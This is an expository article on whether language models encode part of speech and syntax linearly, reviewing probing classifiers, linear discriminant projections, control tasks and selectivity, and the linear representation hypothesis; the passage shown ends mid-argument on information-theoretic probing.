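# Part-of-speech probes, linear discriminant projections and the claim that language models encode syntax linearly

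## What it means to say that a language model encodes syntax linearly

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, usually the next word from the words before it. For every word it processes, it computes long lists of numbers. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from those numbers whether the word is a noun, a verb or another part of speech. They can also project the numbers with a statistical method called linear discriminant analysis and see nouns and verbs form separate clusters. Researchers often cite both results as evidence that the model "encodes syntax linearly".

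The statement that a language model encodes syntax linearly combines several claims, some much easier to establish than others. Separating them takes a little background on how the models work and what linguists mean by syntax.

### Tokens, layers and activations

Virtually all current language models are transformers, a design whose history Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, traces back to earlier work on word vectors. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there:

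new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

This running total is the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation, a vector of typically hundreds or thousands of numbers. The length of that vector is the model's width. The model turns the last layer's activation into a probability for every possible next token.

Older systems such as Word2Vec gave each word the same vector in every sentence. A transformer also starts with a fixed vector for each word, but attention mixes in the context, so the same word can have quite different activations in different sentences. In a model that predicts the next word, that context includes only the words to the left.

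The technical note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains why linear methods are not guaranteed to work on a transformer, even though its layers add their outputs to the residual stream. If a researcher adds a vector v to an activation halfway up the stack, every later layer computes its own output from the altered activation through nonlinear functions. The final activation is therefore not the old one plus v, or plus any simple function of v. Because the architecture does not determine whether a trained model represents grammar linearly, researchers have to test this by experiment.

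### Part of speech and syntax

A word's part of speech is its grammatical class in a particular sentence. For example, "walk" is a verb in "they walk to school" and a noun in "the walk took an hour". Universal Dependencies, an international project that annotates text in many languages, uses 17 part-of-speech tags. Some words can usually be tagged without seeing the sentence, such as "the", which is nearly always a determiner, but words like "walk" cannot.

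Syntax is the wider system of rules and relations that combine words into phrases and sentences. Constituency is how words group into phrases, and phrases into larger phrases. Dependency is which word each word attaches to, and in what role. Agreement makes the form of one word depend on another. Some syntactic relations connect words that are far apart. In "which book did she say that he bought?", the object of "bought" is "which book", at the start of the sentence.

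Part-of-speech tags do not determine a sentence's syntactic structure. "I saw the man with the telescope" has one sequence of tags but two possible structures, depending on who has the telescope. "The man with the children waves" and "the men with the child wave" also share a tag sequence, though their verbs take different forms. To choose "waves", a speaker has to match the verb to "man" rather than to the closer plural noun, "children".

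*Beyond Decodability* (2026) measures how well linear models predict grammatical properties from fastText vectors, which are fixed for each word and so contain no information about the particular sentence. The linear models predicted the right part of speech 62.8% of the time and the right dependency label (the type of link between a word and the word it attaches to) 41.7% of the time. They explained only 3% of the variation in tree depth, which is how far down the sentence structure a word sits. Because a word's part of speech can often be predicted from the word alone, success at predicting it is weak evidence that a language model encodes sentence structure.

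### Probes and projections

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defines a probe as a classifier that maps a model's internal vectors to some property, such as a part-of-speech tag, while the model itself stays fixed. A linear probe computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the activation, W is a matrix with one row of weights per tag, and b holds one constant per tag. Each row gives its tag a score, which is a weighted sum of the entries of h plus the constant. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The researcher fits W and b on words with known tags and then measures accuracy on words that the probe has not seen.

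A linear discriminant projection uses the same kind of labels to choose a few directions along which the class averages lie far apart compared with the spread within each class. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) applies this method to part-of-speech and other labels in models that learn from audio.

The meaning of a good score is less clear. According to Belinkov, researchers have taken such a score to show that the vectors are of good quality, that information is readable or extractable from them, or even how the model does its job, and they often don't define these terms.

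### Four claims in one phrase

"The model encodes part of speech linearly" can mean any of the following.

- The information is present: knowing the activation improves one's guess about the tag.
- The information is linearly decodable: a linear probe predicts the tag above baseline on unseen data.
- The information is linearly encoded: the tag contributes a consistent added vector to the activation, or occupies a fixed subspace of it.
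- The model uses the information: changing the encoded tag inside the model changes its predictions in the way a change of tag should.

The text of a sentence already contains everything a reader needs to tag its parts of speech, so it would be surprising if a model's activations contained no information about them. Small invented examples show how different the presence of this information is from the other things "encodes syntax linearly" can mean.

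An activation can contain a word's part of speech without making it linearly decodable. For example, an activation might have two entries, each either 1 or −1, whose signs match for nouns and differ for verbs. Multiplying the entries always gives the right tag, but no weighted sum does, because no straight line separates (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

Part of speech can be linearly decodable without being linearly encoded. For example, a model might have four words, each on its own axis: "dog" is (1, 0, 0, 0), "cat" is (0, 1, 0, 0), "run" is (0, 0, 1, 0) and "eat" is (0, 0, 0, 1). A probe that adds the first two entries identifies the nouns perfectly. But the two noun vectors have no component in common, and a probe could identify the meaningless class of "dog" and "eat" just as well. The average verb minus the average noun is (−½, −½, ½, ½), and adding that to "dog" gives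 (½, −½, ½, ½). The probe no longer classifies the result as a noun, but it isn't the vector of either verb.

A model can encode part of speech without using it. Suppose each word's vector had one extra entry, 1 for nouns and −1 for verbs, and every later layer multiplied that entry by zero. A probe could then tell nouns from verbs without error, but flipping the entry's sign would not change any of the model's predictions.

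The claims are not strictly ordered by strength, because a feature can be linearly encoded in an activation too crowded for any linear probe to recover it. Suppose an activation is a single number, to which being a noun adds 1 and being plural adds 2. Both properties are linearly encoded because each always adds the same amount. But nouns sit at 1 and 3 and everything else at 0 and 2, so no single cut-off separates them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves a general version of this. In its setup, the activation is f = Az, where z lists the values of m features and the columns of A are the vectors those features add. If at most k features are active at once, a nonlinear method can recover them all from an activation whose width is on the order of k log(m/k). Linear probes need a width of at least the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k), which grows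 nearly with the square of k.

Some published work moves from the claim that syntax is linearly decodable to the claim that the model encodes it linearly. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) finds that linear and nonlinear probes both predict core syntactic features with high accuracy, and concludes that sentence-embedding models encode most syntactic information linearly. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) uses the same comparison to infer whether a property is encoded linearly or nonlinearly. Both kinds of probe would score 100% on the four-word model above. A small gap between them is good evidence that a property is linearly decodable, but it doesn't show how the model put the property there.

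### The linear representation hypothesis

The general idea behind linear encoding is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) state it informally as the idea that high-level concepts are represented as directions in some representation space. It goes back to regularities in word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". In a more grammatical example, the difference between the vectors for "walk" and "walked" is parallel to the difference between those for "swim" and "swam".

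*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers using the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Those papers do not all use it in the same sense.

In the narrowest version of the claim, each property corresponds to one direction. This suits a two-way contrast such as singular and plural, but not a set of 17 part-of-speech tags, because a single line would put them in an order that grammar does not have. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al.) extends the idea to categories with many values by representing each value as a corner of a many-sided shape, so 17 tags would span up to 16 dimensions.

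A broader version of the claim allows a property to occupy a subspace rather than a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found that the days of the week are arranged in a circle and that two models use such circles to do arithmetic with days. Because a circle fits in a plane but not along a single direction, Engels and colleagues count the arrangement as linear in the subspace sense.

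In the third version, an activation is a weighted sum of feature vectors. Chris Olah argues in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that this is the part that matters. Features should combine by addition, and a stronger feature should have a longer vector, whether or not each feature is one-dimensional. For part of speech, this would mean that being a noun adds the same thing to an activation whether the word is plural, capitalised or first in its sentence. That is a strong claim, and a probe's accuracy does not test it directly.

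*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that the direction a probe reads and the vector a model adds, which researchers sometimes treat as one object, behave differently when the units change. If both are (1, 1) and the first axis is rescaled so that every value on it becomes ten times larger, the added vector becomes (10, 1), but the probe has to become (0.1, 1) to give the same readings. The two are now about 79 degrees apart, although nothing about the model has changed. Matching them requires first choosing a way to measure angles and lengths. Park and colleagues made such a choice, which let them explain probing and steering (adding a vector to change the output) in a single account. Lee and colleagues point out, however, that the theory covers only the last layer, just before the model's output.

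The survey also separates a strong hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, from a weak one, that some are. The way models represent the days of the week is evidence against the strong hypothesis. The weak one is hard to refute, because failing to find a linear direction for one feature doesn't rule out finding one for another. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim tied to a particular model, layer, definition of the feature and dataset.

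Whether a linear probe succeeds can depend on how the feature is defined. In work by Nanda and colleagues on a model of the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. If a linear probe does poorly on a linguist's tags, the model may group words into different categories.

### From decoding to representation

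Neuroscientists had a similar problem with brain scans. They train linear classifiers to predict what a person is looking at from a pattern of brain activity, and if the classifier succeeds, many conclude that the pattern represents what the person sees. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the "decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false.

There is a serious argument for the dictum. A powerful nonlinear classifier could extract information that the brain itself cannot. A linear classifier only takes a weighted sum of its inputs, which is roughly what a single downstream neuron could do, so the brain should be able to read whatever the classifier can. Garg and colleagues quote the same defence from work on language models, where a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linear feature in one step.

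Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning that they find some combination of inputs that separates the conditions, whether or not the brain relies on that combination. One study they cite decoded visual motion with 86% accuracy from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, but with only 65% accuracy from V5/MT+, an area specialised for motion. Yet most cells in MT+ encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion at all. A failure to decode information can also mislead. In macaques, researchers could not tell from scans of certain face-selective areas which face the animal saw, although recordings from single neurons showed that the information was strongly represented there.

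Not all of this applies to language models. A brain scan blurs many neurons together, which may explain some of the odd results, whereas a language model's activations are available exactly and in full. But linear classifiers still use any signal that helps separate the classes, as the four-word model shows. Researchers can also edit an activation and observe how the model's output changes, which a brain scan does not allow.

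Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, builds an account of representation around such edits. On this account, activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the system uses that information for its task, and the activations can indicate the property incorrectly. A successful probe shows only that the first criterion is met. The third matters because misrepresentation would explain errors. For example, a model might reject the grammatical sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" because its activations mark "waltzes" as a verb and later layers process it as one. Philosophers disagree about this third criterion, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it but keeps similar versions of the other two.

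To test whether a model uses the information about a property, Harding proposes editing an activation to reduce that information while leaving everything else unchanged. If the model uses the information, its performance should get worse. Reducing the information is hard because nobody knows in advance how the later layers read the property. Harding therefore uses successful probes as a substitute for those layers and suggests, as an assumption open to revision, that the probes be linear. This makes the linear representation hypothesis one of the test's own assumptions. It is also hard to leave everything else unchanged, because one activation carries many properties. If an edit meant to remove the number of "man" in "the man with the children waves" also damages the information about which noun is the subject, the model may get the verb wrong for either reason.

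## Decoding experiments that recover part of speech from activations

Probing experiments most directly test the first two claims, that a model's activations contain information about part of speech and that this information is linearly decodable. *Holmes*, a paper that introduces a benchmark based on linear probes, reports that earlier work covered over 200 probing tasks and 150 language models, but that part of speech was the only task researchers had tried on more than a fifth of those models.

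### One probing experiment, step by step

To test whether part of speech is linearly decodable at a given layer of a language model, a researcher first needs text in which every word has a tag, which Universal Dependencies provides for many languages. An automatic tagger can label far more text than human annotators can, but the probe then learns the tagger's mistakes too. Some tag sets are much finer than the 17 tags of Universal Dependencies, so accuracies from studies that use different tag sets are not directly comparable.

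The model then processes each sentence, and the researcher stores the layer-10 activation for every word. If the model splits a word into several tokens, the researcher has to choose one token's activation. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani use the last token, because earlier work suggests that the meaning of the whole word is available there. In a model that predicts the next word, only the last token's activation can depend on the whole word, but it can't depend on the words that follow. In "I saw her duck to avoid the ball", the words up to and including "duck" don't settle whether "duck" is a noun or a verb, so no probe can get every word of this kind right.

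Next, the researcher fits the probe and leaves the model unchanged. Li and Subramani use ridge regression, which has an exact solution:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

Each row of X is one word's activation. For part of speech, the matching row of Y would have a 1 in the column for the word's tag and 0 everywhere else. I is the identity matrix. A larger λ keeps the weights smaller, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. Multiplying a new activation by W gives one score per tag, and the probe predicts the tag with the highest score.

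Finally, the probe tags words that were not in its training data. The researcher compares its accuracy with a majority baseline, which gives every word the most common tag, and ideally also with a stricter baseline, which gives each word its own most frequent tag. The researcher repeats the procedure at each layer to compare them.

How the researcher splits the data affects what the probe's score means. If the split is by sentence, "table" may occur in both the training and the test sentences, and the probe can tag it correctly just by recognising the word. When the data are split by word instead, every test word is new to the probe, so it has to rely on something that different nouns share.

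### Static word vectors

Belinkov traces the method to two papers from 2015, both about word vectors that stay the same in every sentence. Gupta and colleagues predicted facts about countries and cities. Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, predicted grammatical properties, including part of speech, case and tense, in seven languages. The linear classifier received only one word's vector. With skip-gram vectors, which a network learns by using each word to predict its neighbours, it reached 94.4% on part of speech.

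Köhn also explained that such a result implies each tag occupies a single convex region of the vector space, without holes or separate parts. Because the tag scores are linear, each tag's score at any point between two points x and y is the same weighted average of its scores at x and y. If "noun" has the highest score at both x and y, it therefore has the highest score everywhere between them. Köhn calls this a "fairly strong statement about the structure of the vector space".

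It does rule out some arrangements, such as the earlier example of two entries whose signs match for nouns and differ for verbs. But the nouns in the four-word model also lie in one convex region, even though they share no component.

An earlier group sorted skip-gram vectors into 1,000 clusters without using tags, then matched each cluster to a tag. This gave 85.8% or 81.1% accuracy, depending on how many neighbouring words the vectors were trained on, while Köhn's classifier reached 94.4% in both cases. Köhn suggests that clustering loses information. The classifier was also trained with the tags, so it could use directions that separate them well even if those directions account for little of the overall variation. A probe can therefore score highly when part of speech is only a minor feature of the space.

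Accuracy also depends on the number of dimensions. When Köhn cut the vectors from 200 dimensions to 10, average accuracy across all the tasks fell by about 23 percentage points for skip-gram, but by only 8 for vectors trained on grammatically linked words instead of neighbouring ones.

A static vector ignores context, so Köhn estimated the best possible score by giving each word its most frequent tag. The better vectors came close to that score, which means they were about as informative about part of speech as the identity of the word. Testing whether a model uses context to determine a tag required a model whose vectors vary with context.

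### Translation models

Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016), in *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, probed recurrent networks that translate English into French or German. These networks read a sentence one word at a time and update a vector after each one. They trained logistic regression to predict part of speech from these vectors, using 87,366 words with 45 possible tags, and tested it on another 9,317 words. They ran the same test on autoencoders, networks trained to output the sentence they have just read. The regression beat the majority baseline on all the models, but by much more on the translation systems.

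The contrast was even sharper for voice (whether a sentence is active or passive). Always guessing "active" was right 82.8% of the time. A probe on the English–French system reached 92.8%, while a probe on an autoencoder reached 82.7%. Yet the autoencoders could reproduce their input almost perfectly from the same vector, so the information about voice must have been there without being linearly decodable. Processing sentences therefore isn't enough to make a network encode grammar in a linearly decodable way, and the task it learns makes a difference.

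Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, extended the work to Arabic, Hebrew, German, French and Czech. They compared systems that received each word as a unit with systems that received its letters:

| Translation system | Tagging accuracy, whole words | Tagging accuracy, letters |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic to English | 80.3% | 93.7% |
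| Arabic to Hebrew | 78.2% | 92.5% |
| German to English | 87.7% | 94.6% |

Arabic writes "the" as a prefix and marks many plurals with a suffix, so the letters of a word provide much of the evidence for its tag. In the Arabic–Hebrew system, using letters raised the score by 37.6 points for words that had not occurred in training. These probes were therefore partly recovering spelling.

Those figures come from a nonlinear probe with a hidden layer. Belinkov and colleagues mention that a linear probe scored lower but showed similar trends. *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (2019) describes similar experiments with a linear classifier, which beat the majority baseline every time.

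Both groups found that part of speech was easier to predict from the first layer than from the second. *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues, 2018) found that higher layers were better for predicting tags that describe meaning. A model that does better at its own task does not always give better results in part-of-speech probing. In the 2017 experiments, adding a second layer improved the translations even though that layer was worse for part-of-speech tagging. An Arabic autoencoder reproduced its input extremely well, but its vectors were worse for tagging than those of the translation systems.

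### BERT, layer by layer

BERT is a transformer that learns by filling in hidden words, and it can use the text on both sides of each word. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) tested at which of BERT's layers eight kinds of linguistic label become predictable. The labels ranged from part of speech to coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing).

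Each probe read a weighted sum of several layers and learned the weights together with the classifier. Tenney and colleagues trained a series of these probes, the first with access only to layer 0, the second to layers 0 and 1, and so on up the stack. If Δₗ is the improvement from adding layer l, and L is the last layer, the "expected layer" is

(1·Δ₁ + 2·Δ₂ + … + L·Δ_L) / (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_L)

For example, if a probe scored 89 with layer 0 alone, 93 after adding layer 1 and 95 after adding layer 2, with no improvement after that, the expected layer would be (1 × 4 + 2 × 2)/6, or about 1.3.

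Part of speech came earliest, followed by phrases, dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. This is roughly the order in which older language-processing software ran its steps. The average depth of the learned weights gave the same order but placed every task deeper. In the 24-layer version of BERT, the largest improvements for many tasks came in layers 1 to 7, while the weights were highest in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues think the probes get easy cases right in early layers because shallow cues are enough, while harder cases need more layers.

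The expected layer excludes the tags that the probe gets right at layer 0, where each token still has its fixed starting vector. These were 89% of part-of-speech tags, so the finding that BERT works out part of speech in its early layers concerns at most the remaining 11%. Context matters in these harder cases. In a sentence beginning "china today blacked out a cnn interview", the probes first labelled "today" a common noun, but with access to more layers they labelled it a proper noun, which is correct because China Today is a television network here.

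Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined this ordering with a probe that also accounts for a token's position, the stage of training and the random seed. They found stronger regularities than those tied to layer depth, and doubt that depth is the best way to explain how BERT works. Tenney and colleagues themselves cautioned that "the observation of a pattern does not tell us how it is used."

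Part of speech also appears early in training. In *Language Models Learn POS First*, Saphra and Lopez (2018) measured how strongly a small recurrent language model's activations correlated with those of a separate part-of-speech tagger as the language model trained on Wikipedia. The correlation was high almost immediately, rose further and then declined slightly. The correlation with a network trained to recognise the article's topic kept rising throughout training.

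### Word forms in 25 models

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani tested whether the older findings hold for more recent models, covering 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, and six languages. Their probes predict a word's lexeme and its inflection, both of which are related to part of speech. The lexeme is the dictionary word behind a form, so "walk" and "walked" share a lexeme. Inflection is a grammatical form such as plural or past tense, which "walked" shares with "jumped". Inflection is more closely related to part of speech than the lexeme is, since any word in the past tense is a verb.

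Li and Subramani trained a linear probe and a nonlinear one, with a hidden layer of 64 units, at every layer of the models. The linear probe's accuracy for English inflection stayed between about 90% and 100% across all layers. It was slightly lower for Turkish, at 80–90%. The nonlinear probe followed the same pattern. Accuracy did not decline in the upper layers, as researchers had found it did for part of speech in translation models. Inflection was already predictable at the earliest training stages they tested.

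The lexeme became harder to predict with depth. In English, linear accuracy began at 80–100% and fell in every family of models, and in Turkish it fell from 95% to 25%. The nonlinear probe did slightly better at most depths. *Model Internal Sleuthing* describes this as lexical identity becoming "increasingly non-linear" in deeper layers. But the nonlinear probe's accuracy fell too. If the information had only changed from linear to nonlinear form, a good enough nonlinear probe should have kept finding it. Some of the information may have disappeared, or 64 hidden units may have been too few for this task, since there are far more lexemes than inflections to tell apart.

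The nonlinear probe's small advantage on lexemes disappears when Li and Subramani subtract the accuracy that each kind of probe reaches on arbitrary labels. They conclude that some of the extra accuracy comes from memorisation. For inflection, the two kinds of probe perform so similarly that the comparison gives no evidence of a nonlinear code that the linear probe misses. This is good evidence that inflection is linearly decodable, but it does not show that the model adds the same vector to every past-tense verb.

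### A model trained on text from a known grammar

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Transparency at the Source*, trained small language models on 7.5 million new sentences that they generated from a grammar whose rules each have a probability. One kind of rule, for example, says that a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase. Software learned the 2.5 million rules from 500,000 sentences in books. Nobody knows how good a model's predictions could be on ordinary text, but with the grammar Jumelet and Zuidema could calculate the true probability of any word in any position and compare it with a model's estimate. They also knew every word's tag for certain, since the grammar chooses a tag first and then a word to go with it.

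One study probed an 8-layer DeBERTa model (a relative of BERT) with a width of 256. The data were split by word, so the probe was tested on words it had not been trained on, and its accuracy was about 90%. Part of speech was consistently predictable from around layer 3 onward, with no decline in the upper layers. Accuracy stopped improving about 40% of the way through the model's training.

Jumelet and Zuidema then correlated the probability that the probe gave to each word's correct tag with three other quantities. The correlation was 0.54 with the word's true probability under the grammar, 0.59 with the probability the language model gave the word, and −0.51 with the gap between those two probabilities. The probe therefore tended to do worse where the model's predictions were further from the true probabilities. They conclude that representing part of speech is "a prerequisite for competent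 language model performance".

The correlations don't support a conclusion that strong. The first, 0.54, is between the probe's success and a word's true probability, which is set by the grammar and which the model cannot affect. Words that are likely in their position are easier for the probe. They may be easier for the model too, in which case both would do well on the same words even if the model never used the information the probe reads. Comparing only words with equal true probabilities would remove this explanation, but other sources of difficulty, such as how rare a word is, could produce the same pattern. Showing that part of speech is a prerequisite would take an edit of the kind Harding proposes, which removes the information and makes the model's predictions worse.

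### How far the decoding evidence reaches

Those who believe that language models encode part of speech linearly can make a good case from these experiments. Simple classifiers recover part of speech, or inflection, from static vectors, recurrent networks and transformers, in languages as different as Arabic, Turkish and English. The comparison with autoencoders shows that not every vector computed from a sentence allows this, and that training a network to translate makes grammar much easier to recover. None of these networks was given part-of-speech labels, yet the distinction between classes appears early in training and persists through the layers of recent models. The model's next layer could also perform a linear readout in one step. On this view, the simplest explanation is that grammatical class helps a network predict or translate text, so the network learns it and stores it in a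 form that later layers can easily use.

This evidence firmly establishes that the information is present, and the successful linear probes on held-out data establish that it is linearly decodable.

The evidence that part of speech is linearly encoded is weaker. Jumelet and Zuidema's probe tagged words it wasn't trained on, so the activations of different nouns must have something in common. If every word had its own separate axis, the probe would have learned nothing about the new words' axes and couldn't have tagged them. The common element could be a single vector that the model adds to every noun, or it could equally be a mixture of properties that tend to go together in nouns, such as following "the" or standing before a verb, with different nouns having different parts of the mixture. The probe's accuracy alone can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

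None of these experiments shows that the model uses the information. Li and Subramani come closest with a test in which they edited activations. To turn a past-tense verb into an "-ing" form, they took the average activation of each class, added a multiple of the difference between the averages to the verb's activation, and checked whether their linear probe's prediction changed. It usually did, but this is almost guaranteed for any probe that works. Let m₁ and m₂ be the averages of the two classes and let w be the second class's weights minus the first's. If the probe classifies both averages correctly, then w·m₂ must be greater than w·m₁. Adding λ(m₂ − m₁) to any activation therefore changes the difference between the two scores by λw·(m₂ − m₁), which is positive and grows with λ, so a large enough edit will always make the probe score the second class above the first, whether or not the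 model uses that direction. Li and Subramani acknowledge that they measured the effect on the probe and not on the text the model produces.

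## Control experiments that separate the model's contribution from word identity and from the probe

A probe can tag words accurately for reasons that have little to do with how a language model processes grammar. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so an activation that only identifies the word is enough to tag most of them. The probe also trains on many labelled words, and it may learn rules from them that the model doesn't contain. Control experiments estimate how much accuracy word identity and the probe's own learning would each produce alone.

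### Commonest tags and untrained networks

The simplest control is to always give each word its most frequent tag. If "walk" is usually a verb in the training text, this baseline tags it as a verb every time, even where it is a noun. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found that this baseline tags 89.9% of words correctly in newspaper text with 45 possible tags. A probe accuracy of 90% is therefore no evidence that the model has used the surrounding words.

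A second control replaces the trained model with an untrained one. Zhang and Bowman trained a probe with one hidden layer on vectors from a recurrent network whose weights they had left at random values between −0.1 and 0.1. They also trained probes of this kind on vectors from networks that they had trained on language modelling, translation and other tasks.

| Source of the tags | All probe training data | 1% of probe training data |
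|---|---|---|
| Commonest tag of each word | 89.9% | 81.8% |
| Probe on untrained network, first layer | 93.8% | 74.5% |
| Probe on best trained language model | 97.0% | 94.8% |

The untrained network has learned no grammar, but its vector for each word mixes information about that word and its neighbours. With enough labelled examples, a probe can learn which mixtures go with which tags, such as that "walk" is a noun when the mixture includes "the". Zhang and Bowman tested this explanation by training probes to identify a neighbouring word from the same vector. The probes did better on the untrained networks than on any of the trained ones. With only 1% of the labelled data, the training set contains too few combinations of words for the probe to learn these associations, and its accuracy on the untrained network falls below that of simply giving each word its most common tag.

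With all the labelled data, giving each word its most common tag gets 10.1% of words wrong, compared with 6.2% for the probe on the untrained network and 3.0% for the probe on the best language model. Training the network therefore removes about half of the probe's errors. This benefit is much smaller than an accuracy of 97% suggests on its own. It is larger when labelled data are scarce, because the probe then depends more on how the network arranges its activations.

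Earlier researchers who probed translation models found that part of speech was easier to predict from the first layer than from the second. Accuracy also fell in Zhang and Bowman's untrained networks, from 93.8% in the first layer to 90.3% in the second. Some of the pattern may therefore come from the network's design rather than from anything it learned about grammar.

Zhang and Bowman repeated the experiment with 1,327 supertags, which capture more about sentence structure than part-of-speech tags do because they specify how a word can combine with its neighbours. For example, a verb's supertag records whether the verb takes an object. Giving each word its most common supertag was only 71.6% accurate, while the best language model reached 93.1%. But the untrained network reached 85.4%, so access to neighbouring words accounts for a large part of that difference too.

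### Random labels and selectivity

Probing an untrained network shows how well a probe can do without a trained model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained model and replaced the part-of-speech tags with random ones. Their control task assigns each word in the vocabulary one random tag wherever it occurs, so "walk" might always be tagged as a determiner and "the" as an adverb. They drew the random tags in the same proportions as the real ones.

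Nothing about the grammar of a word helps to predict its random tag. The probe has to identify the word and memorise the label that goes with it, and for words that were not in its training data it can only guess. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real tags − accuracy on the random tags

They tested probes on ELMo, a recurrent language model with two layers that use context, on top of a layer of fixed word vectors. The results for the first of the two context layers were:

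| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The nonlinear probe with 1,000 units gained only 0.1 points on the real tags but more than 21 on the random ones. Its success on real tags is therefore weak evidence of how the model arranges them, because it could have learned almost any labelling of the vocabulary. Hewitt and Liang made such probes more selective by shrinking the hidden layer. They also tried the usual method of restraining probes, dropout, which switches off random units during training, but it did not reliably improve selectivity.

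The linear probe is better in this respect, but its 71.2% on meaningless labels is still high. It can score this well because the space has so many dimensions. In 1,024 dimensions, the width of ELMo's layers, a linear classifier can fit any labeling of 1,025 points unless the points lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, and about a thousand common words make up most of ordinary text. In the four-word model described earlier, where each word has its own axis, a linear probe would score 100% on both real and random tags, so its selectivity would be zero.

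This makes selectivity useful evidence about linear encoding. If the activations of different nouns had nothing in common, real tags would be no easier to fit than random ones. In ELMo, real tags are much easier to fit, even for a linear probe that uses only 10 of the 1,024 dimensions. The nouns could still share a mixture of correlated properties instead of one added vector.

Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second context layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). On an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, the probe's accuracy was 96.3%, almost as high as on the second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are harder to identify from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on something the model has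 learned about grammar.

### What subtracting the control score can establish

Some later work takes selectivity to prove more than this. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) treats it as a measure that isolates the linguistic knowledge encoded in the model. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to mean that "the representation genuinely encodes the target property".

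Accuracy on random tags measures how much a probe could memorise, but the probe may memorise more or less than that when it learns the real tags. A selectivity of 26 points therefore does not mean that grammar accounts for 26 points of the accuracy and memorisation for the other 71. High selectivity also doesn't require context. Fixed word vectors in which nouns lie close together would make real tags easier to fit than random ones, although such vectors can never distinguish the noun "walk" from the verb.

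*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether the control score measures the probe rather than the model. It obtains tags by prompting the language model instead of training a separate classifier on its activations. This method scored 74.48% on random tags, about 20 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it appeared less selective than the other probes, although a different test in the same paper suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang had assumed that a model's activations cannot contain random tags, but each random tag depends only on the word, which activations usually identify. A high control score can therefore reflect information in the model as well as the probe's capacity to memorise.

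A control also rules out only the shortcut it reproduces. Random tags assigned by word don't measure how much a probe gains by recognising the neighbouring words, which helped probes on Zhang and Bowman's untrained networks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to a different shortcut. Its probes predict whether a state copied from a model's written reasoning will help the model answer correctly. Early states help more often than late ones, so a probe could gain accuracy from position alone, and the control therefore assigns random labels by position instead of by word. Discriminant projections need their own control, such as shuffled labels, because they can separate classes even when the labels are meaningless.

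### The objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the whole idea of restricting the probe. If probing is meant to find out how much information activations contain about a tag, they argue, the quantity to estimate is mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here T is the tag and R the activation. H(T) is the average uncertainty about the tag before seeing the activation, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe can only overestimate the remaining uncertainty, because it may not use all the information in the activation and can't use any that isn't there. The most accurate probe therefore gives the best estimate, however complicated it is. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that extracts the tags from the activations and one that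 learns the task.

The argument then turns against probing itself. A model computes its activations from the sentence, and no computation can add information about the tags that the sentence lacked. In principle, it doesn't lose any either. Two different sentences will practically never produce exactly the same activations, so someone with unlimited computing power could work out the sentence from them. It follows that

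I(T; activations) = I(T; sentence)

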